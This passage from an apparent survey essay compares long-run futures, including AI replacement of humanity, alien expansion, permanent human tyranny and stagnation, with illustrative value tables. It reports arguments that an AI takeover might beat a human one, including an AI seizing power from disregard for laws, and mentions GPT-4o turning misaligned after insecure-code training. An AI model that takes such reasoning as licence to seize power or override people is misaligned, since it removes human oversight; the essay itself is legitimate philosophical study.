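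Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. These figures depend on humanity being early, and it would be less early if planets around small stars cannot support advanced life for long. The estimate of the second parameter also assumes that humanity is a random sample from a class of civilisations, the kind of reasoning that makes the doomsday argument so contentious.

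In *Quantifying Anthropic Effects on the Fermi Paradox* (2019), Lukas Finnveden expects other civilisations to have occupied 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrives, if one accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers. If we did not take the remainder, they would eventually reach about 70% of it, and the other 30% or so would stay empty.

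Suppose the best use of Earth's available share is worth 100 points, and aliens would use their part of it half as well. If humanity dies out and leaves no successors, aliens get 70% of the share, which is worth 35 points, so humanity's survival and success add 65 points rather than 100. Expanding machines that feel nothing would keep the aliens out and leave 0 points, which is much worse than an empty Earth. If alien civilisations were worthless too, the two outcomes would be equally bad, and if alien civilisations were full of misery, the machines would be the better outcome.

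Nobody knows much about alien values. Soares thinks most alien-run regions would be either pretty good or "meh". He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at only one to two or one to three, though he admits he may be seriously mistaken about consciousness. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which introduces a series of posts on this subject, criticises earlier research for estimating how common such civilisations are while barely beginning to compare what they would do with their resources.

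The series considers a case in which other civilisations would claim most resources whatever humanity did, and would be about as valuable as humanity's. Preventing extinction would then matter less for the long-run future, and ensuring that any AI that expands from Earth is aligned would matter more, because a misaligned one would displace civilisations that might have done better.

### Permanent human tyranny

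In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note for the think tank Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that if one person or a small group used AI to seize the world, the result may be worse than a takeover by AI itself, although people who worry about machines taking over often assume human control would be preferable. He considers today's AI models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and attributes this to how each was formed. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour.

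But the comparison should be between the kinds of human and AI that would seize power. Davidson thinks this counts against the AI, because people know much less about the values of future AIs than about the range of human values. Suppose that human values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 3, where higher is better. If anyone who scores below −2 seizes power, the humans who do so score −2.4 on average and the AIs score −3.6, even though AIs overall score higher than humans.

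Davidson then argues that an AI with good goals might still take over because it lacked respect for laws and other people's freedom, and that developers may find it harder to instill this respect than good goals. On this view, bad values are not the main thing that separates usurpers from others, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI's goals were bad. If it were no evidence at all, AI usurpers in the example would score 1 on average, like other AIs.

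People who seize power are likely to be unusually ruthless and self-absorbed. They may be sadistic or want revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely with an AI. They are also more likely than an AI to make catastrophic mistakes, though they could avoid these by taking an AI's advice. But a dictator with unlimited wealth might become kinder, having less to gain from mistreating people. Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

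Davidson identifies a weakness in his own case. Future models will do much of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, where a program checks whether they succeeded. This rewards efficiency and determination more than kindness, and an AI driven by those traits might fill the future with things of little value to anyone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader thought Davidson would be right if training methods stayed the same, but expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results. Another pointed out that AIs trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. GPT-4o began to recommend enslaving humans after a little training on insecure code, so the niceness of today's models is fragile and a poor basis for predicting how future models will behave.

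The most important disagreement was about extinction. One reader argued that almost no human wants to kill everyone, because even a tyrant wants other people to love or fear him. An opponent replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, and that a dictator who could have funnier, friendlier and more attractive AI companions might have little use for humans. Nobody can test this, because no tyrant has had such power. But people commonly want an audience, and we have no comparable reason to expect an AI with unfamiliar goals to keep humans alive.

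That reader also thought any surviving population, however oppressed, would still have a chance of a better future. A tyranny with a 1% chance of ending each century would last 10,000 years on average, which is short compared with the time humanity might have afterwards. The argument fails if the tyranny is permanent, and advanced AI could help make it permanent. *Alignment to Evil* warns that an authoritarian ruler who understood superintelligence would use his army and police to take control of any project close to building it. It also cites a survey in which a tenth of people said they would want to create a hell of eternal suffering. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do, but even a much smaller share would matter if one of those people held absolute power.

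### Stagnation and a modest human future

Stagnation is a milder alternative. If a shrinking population stopped making discoveries, people could still live comfortably for a long time. If ten million people remained for a million years and each lived for a century, about 100 billion would be born, nearly as many as have ever lived. Bostrom has nonetheless counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But stagnation, unlike replacement, might end. Soares thinks that if groups of "pilgrims" can always leave and try new ways of organising themselves, even humans of present intelligence would eventually settle a great many stars. Without that freedom, he sees a large chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state.

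Some people want to avoid stagnation without building superintelligence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that humanity refuse to build uncontrollable AI, at least for a while, and build many other kinds that remain tools. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) questions how much humanity would lose by refusing. It finds too little reason to believe that people are close to building a superintelligence that could solve humanity's major problems, and objects to making climate change worse in the meantime. That is a good argument against sacrificing much for an early superintelligence, but it is less relevant to how valuable one might eventually be.

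*Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill, some written with Fin Moorhouse, suggests that even a human future that went well could fall far short of the best. It separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best possible, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Raising Surviving to 100% would add 2 percentage points (20% of 10%), while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 72 (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much.

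Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* explains why Flourishing might be so low. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a nearly perfect future is a narrower target than what they call the easy eutopia view suggests. On that view, a society could reach one in many different ways without aiming for it. One serious moral mistake, such as mistreating immense numbers of digital minds, could cancel most of the value of an otherwise excellent future. Smaller failures also compound. A society that achieves 70% of what is possible in each of six respects achieves only 12% overall if these multiply.

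A wonderful civilisation confined to the solar system would achieve almost none of the value possible if value keeps growing with resources, but it might be close to the best possible future if value levels off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares reaching a near-best future to an expedition's search for a small, distant island. Humanity might reach such a future if most people came to accept the right moral view and acted on it, or if the few who did could strike good bargains with everyone else.

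These shortfalls also affect aligned superintelligence. In the earlier example, if H, the value of a human future without superintelligence, fell from 60 to 1 because humanity stayed near home, the highest tolerable AI risk would rise from 46% to 99%. But people who controlled a superintelligence could also make moral mistakes on a vast scale. If that reduced G, the value of a good outcome, from 100 to 10, the highest tolerable risk would drop from 99% to 91%. A modest future also leaves people free to build superintelligence later, which the example doesn't count.

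### When replacement is worse than nothing

All of this assumes that filling the universe with life is good if it goes well. Brian Tomasik, a researcher who gives priority to preventing suffering, argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. Many people care deeply about humanity's spread into space, so rather than try to stop them, he would let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

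Spacefaring machines could cause suffering unintentionally, for example by running detailed simulations that contained conscious beings or by using workers that felt pain. Sotala and Gloor note that a superintelligence could also prevent large-scale suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies such dangers, distinguishes between suffering caused by uncontrolled AI, by controlled AI "gone bad", and by "near misses", in which an AI's makers almost succeed in aligning it. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to fill the universe with minds, but one whose goal is to create conscious beings, and which is mistaken about what is good for them, might create trillions of miserable ones. Soares similarly expects conscious aliens to produce both the best outcomes and the worst.

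This makes it hard to say whether human-led expansion would involve less suffering. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Tomasik saw a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Tomasik's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* accordingly says that readers who prefer controlled AI should generally want progress to be slow, while those who prefer uncontrolled AI should want it to be fast.

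Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic about human descendants, whom they expect to care about the welfare of conscious beings. They think most future suffering would come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use later opportunities to improve matters. They therefore see little value in keeping humanity alive just so it can decide later whether to expand. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets across all possible futures, since survival does not by itself make the future better. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds that an AI aligned with present values could make the flaws in those values permanent.

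Torres has argued that colonies spread across space would become so different, and so afraid of one another, that they would fight endless wars. In reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that planners should consider suffering but calls this argument "largely flawed and unpersuasive". It argues that letting such arguments delay human settlement of space is a greater danger.

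Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh suffering against happiness. Suppose human-led expansion creates 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and unaligned machines create no happiness and 2 units of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness, human expansion is worth 95 and machine expansion −2. Human expansion becomes worse than nothing if suffering counts more than 20 times as much, and worse than machine expansion if it counts more than about 33 times as much. Someone who weighs suffering that heavily would prefer unaligned machines to a human future that most people would consider very good. If the machines created 6 units of suffering instead of 2, human expansion would be better however much suffering counts.

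### Four futures under three outlooks

The table below gives illustrative values to four futures. In the first, conscious and mostly happy machines kill everyone and spread through space. In the second, a pandemic kills everyone and nobody takes humanity's place. In the third, a human tyrant rules the Earth permanently, and people's lives are poor but worth living. In the fourth, people live well in the solar system without superintelligence.

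The person-affecting column shows the years of good life left to an average person alive today. In the impersonal column, the best possible future is 100, and the last column shows only suffering. Values can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Future | Person-affecting | Impersonal, with conscious machines | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 (joint last) | 25 (first) | −50 (last) |
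| Empty Earth | 0 (joint last) | 0 (last) | 0 (first) |
| Permanent tyranny | 10 (second) | 2 (third) | −5 (third) |
| Modest human future | 40 (first) | 10 (second) | −1 (second) |

If the machines are not conscious, replacement falls from first place to joint last in the impersonal column and rises from last place to joint first in the suffering-focused column. With these values, someone with an impersonal outlook should prefer replacement to the modest human future only if the machines are more than 40% likely to be conscious.

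On the person-affecting outlook, replacement's rank depends on whether the machines kill people. If they took power but left everyone with 40 good years, replacement would tie with the modest human future, and it would come first if they also cured ageing. Tyranny would fall to last if life under it were worse than death, especially if the tyrant used new medicine to keep his victims alive.

Aliens could move replacement from first place to last in the impersonal ranking, even though the machines are conscious and mostly happy. Suppose again that aliens would take 70% of the available space and use it half as well as possible, which adds 35 points to every future that leaves that space to them. The modest human future is then worth 45, tyranny 37 and an empty Earth 35. Replacement is still worth 25, because the machines have taken the space themselves.
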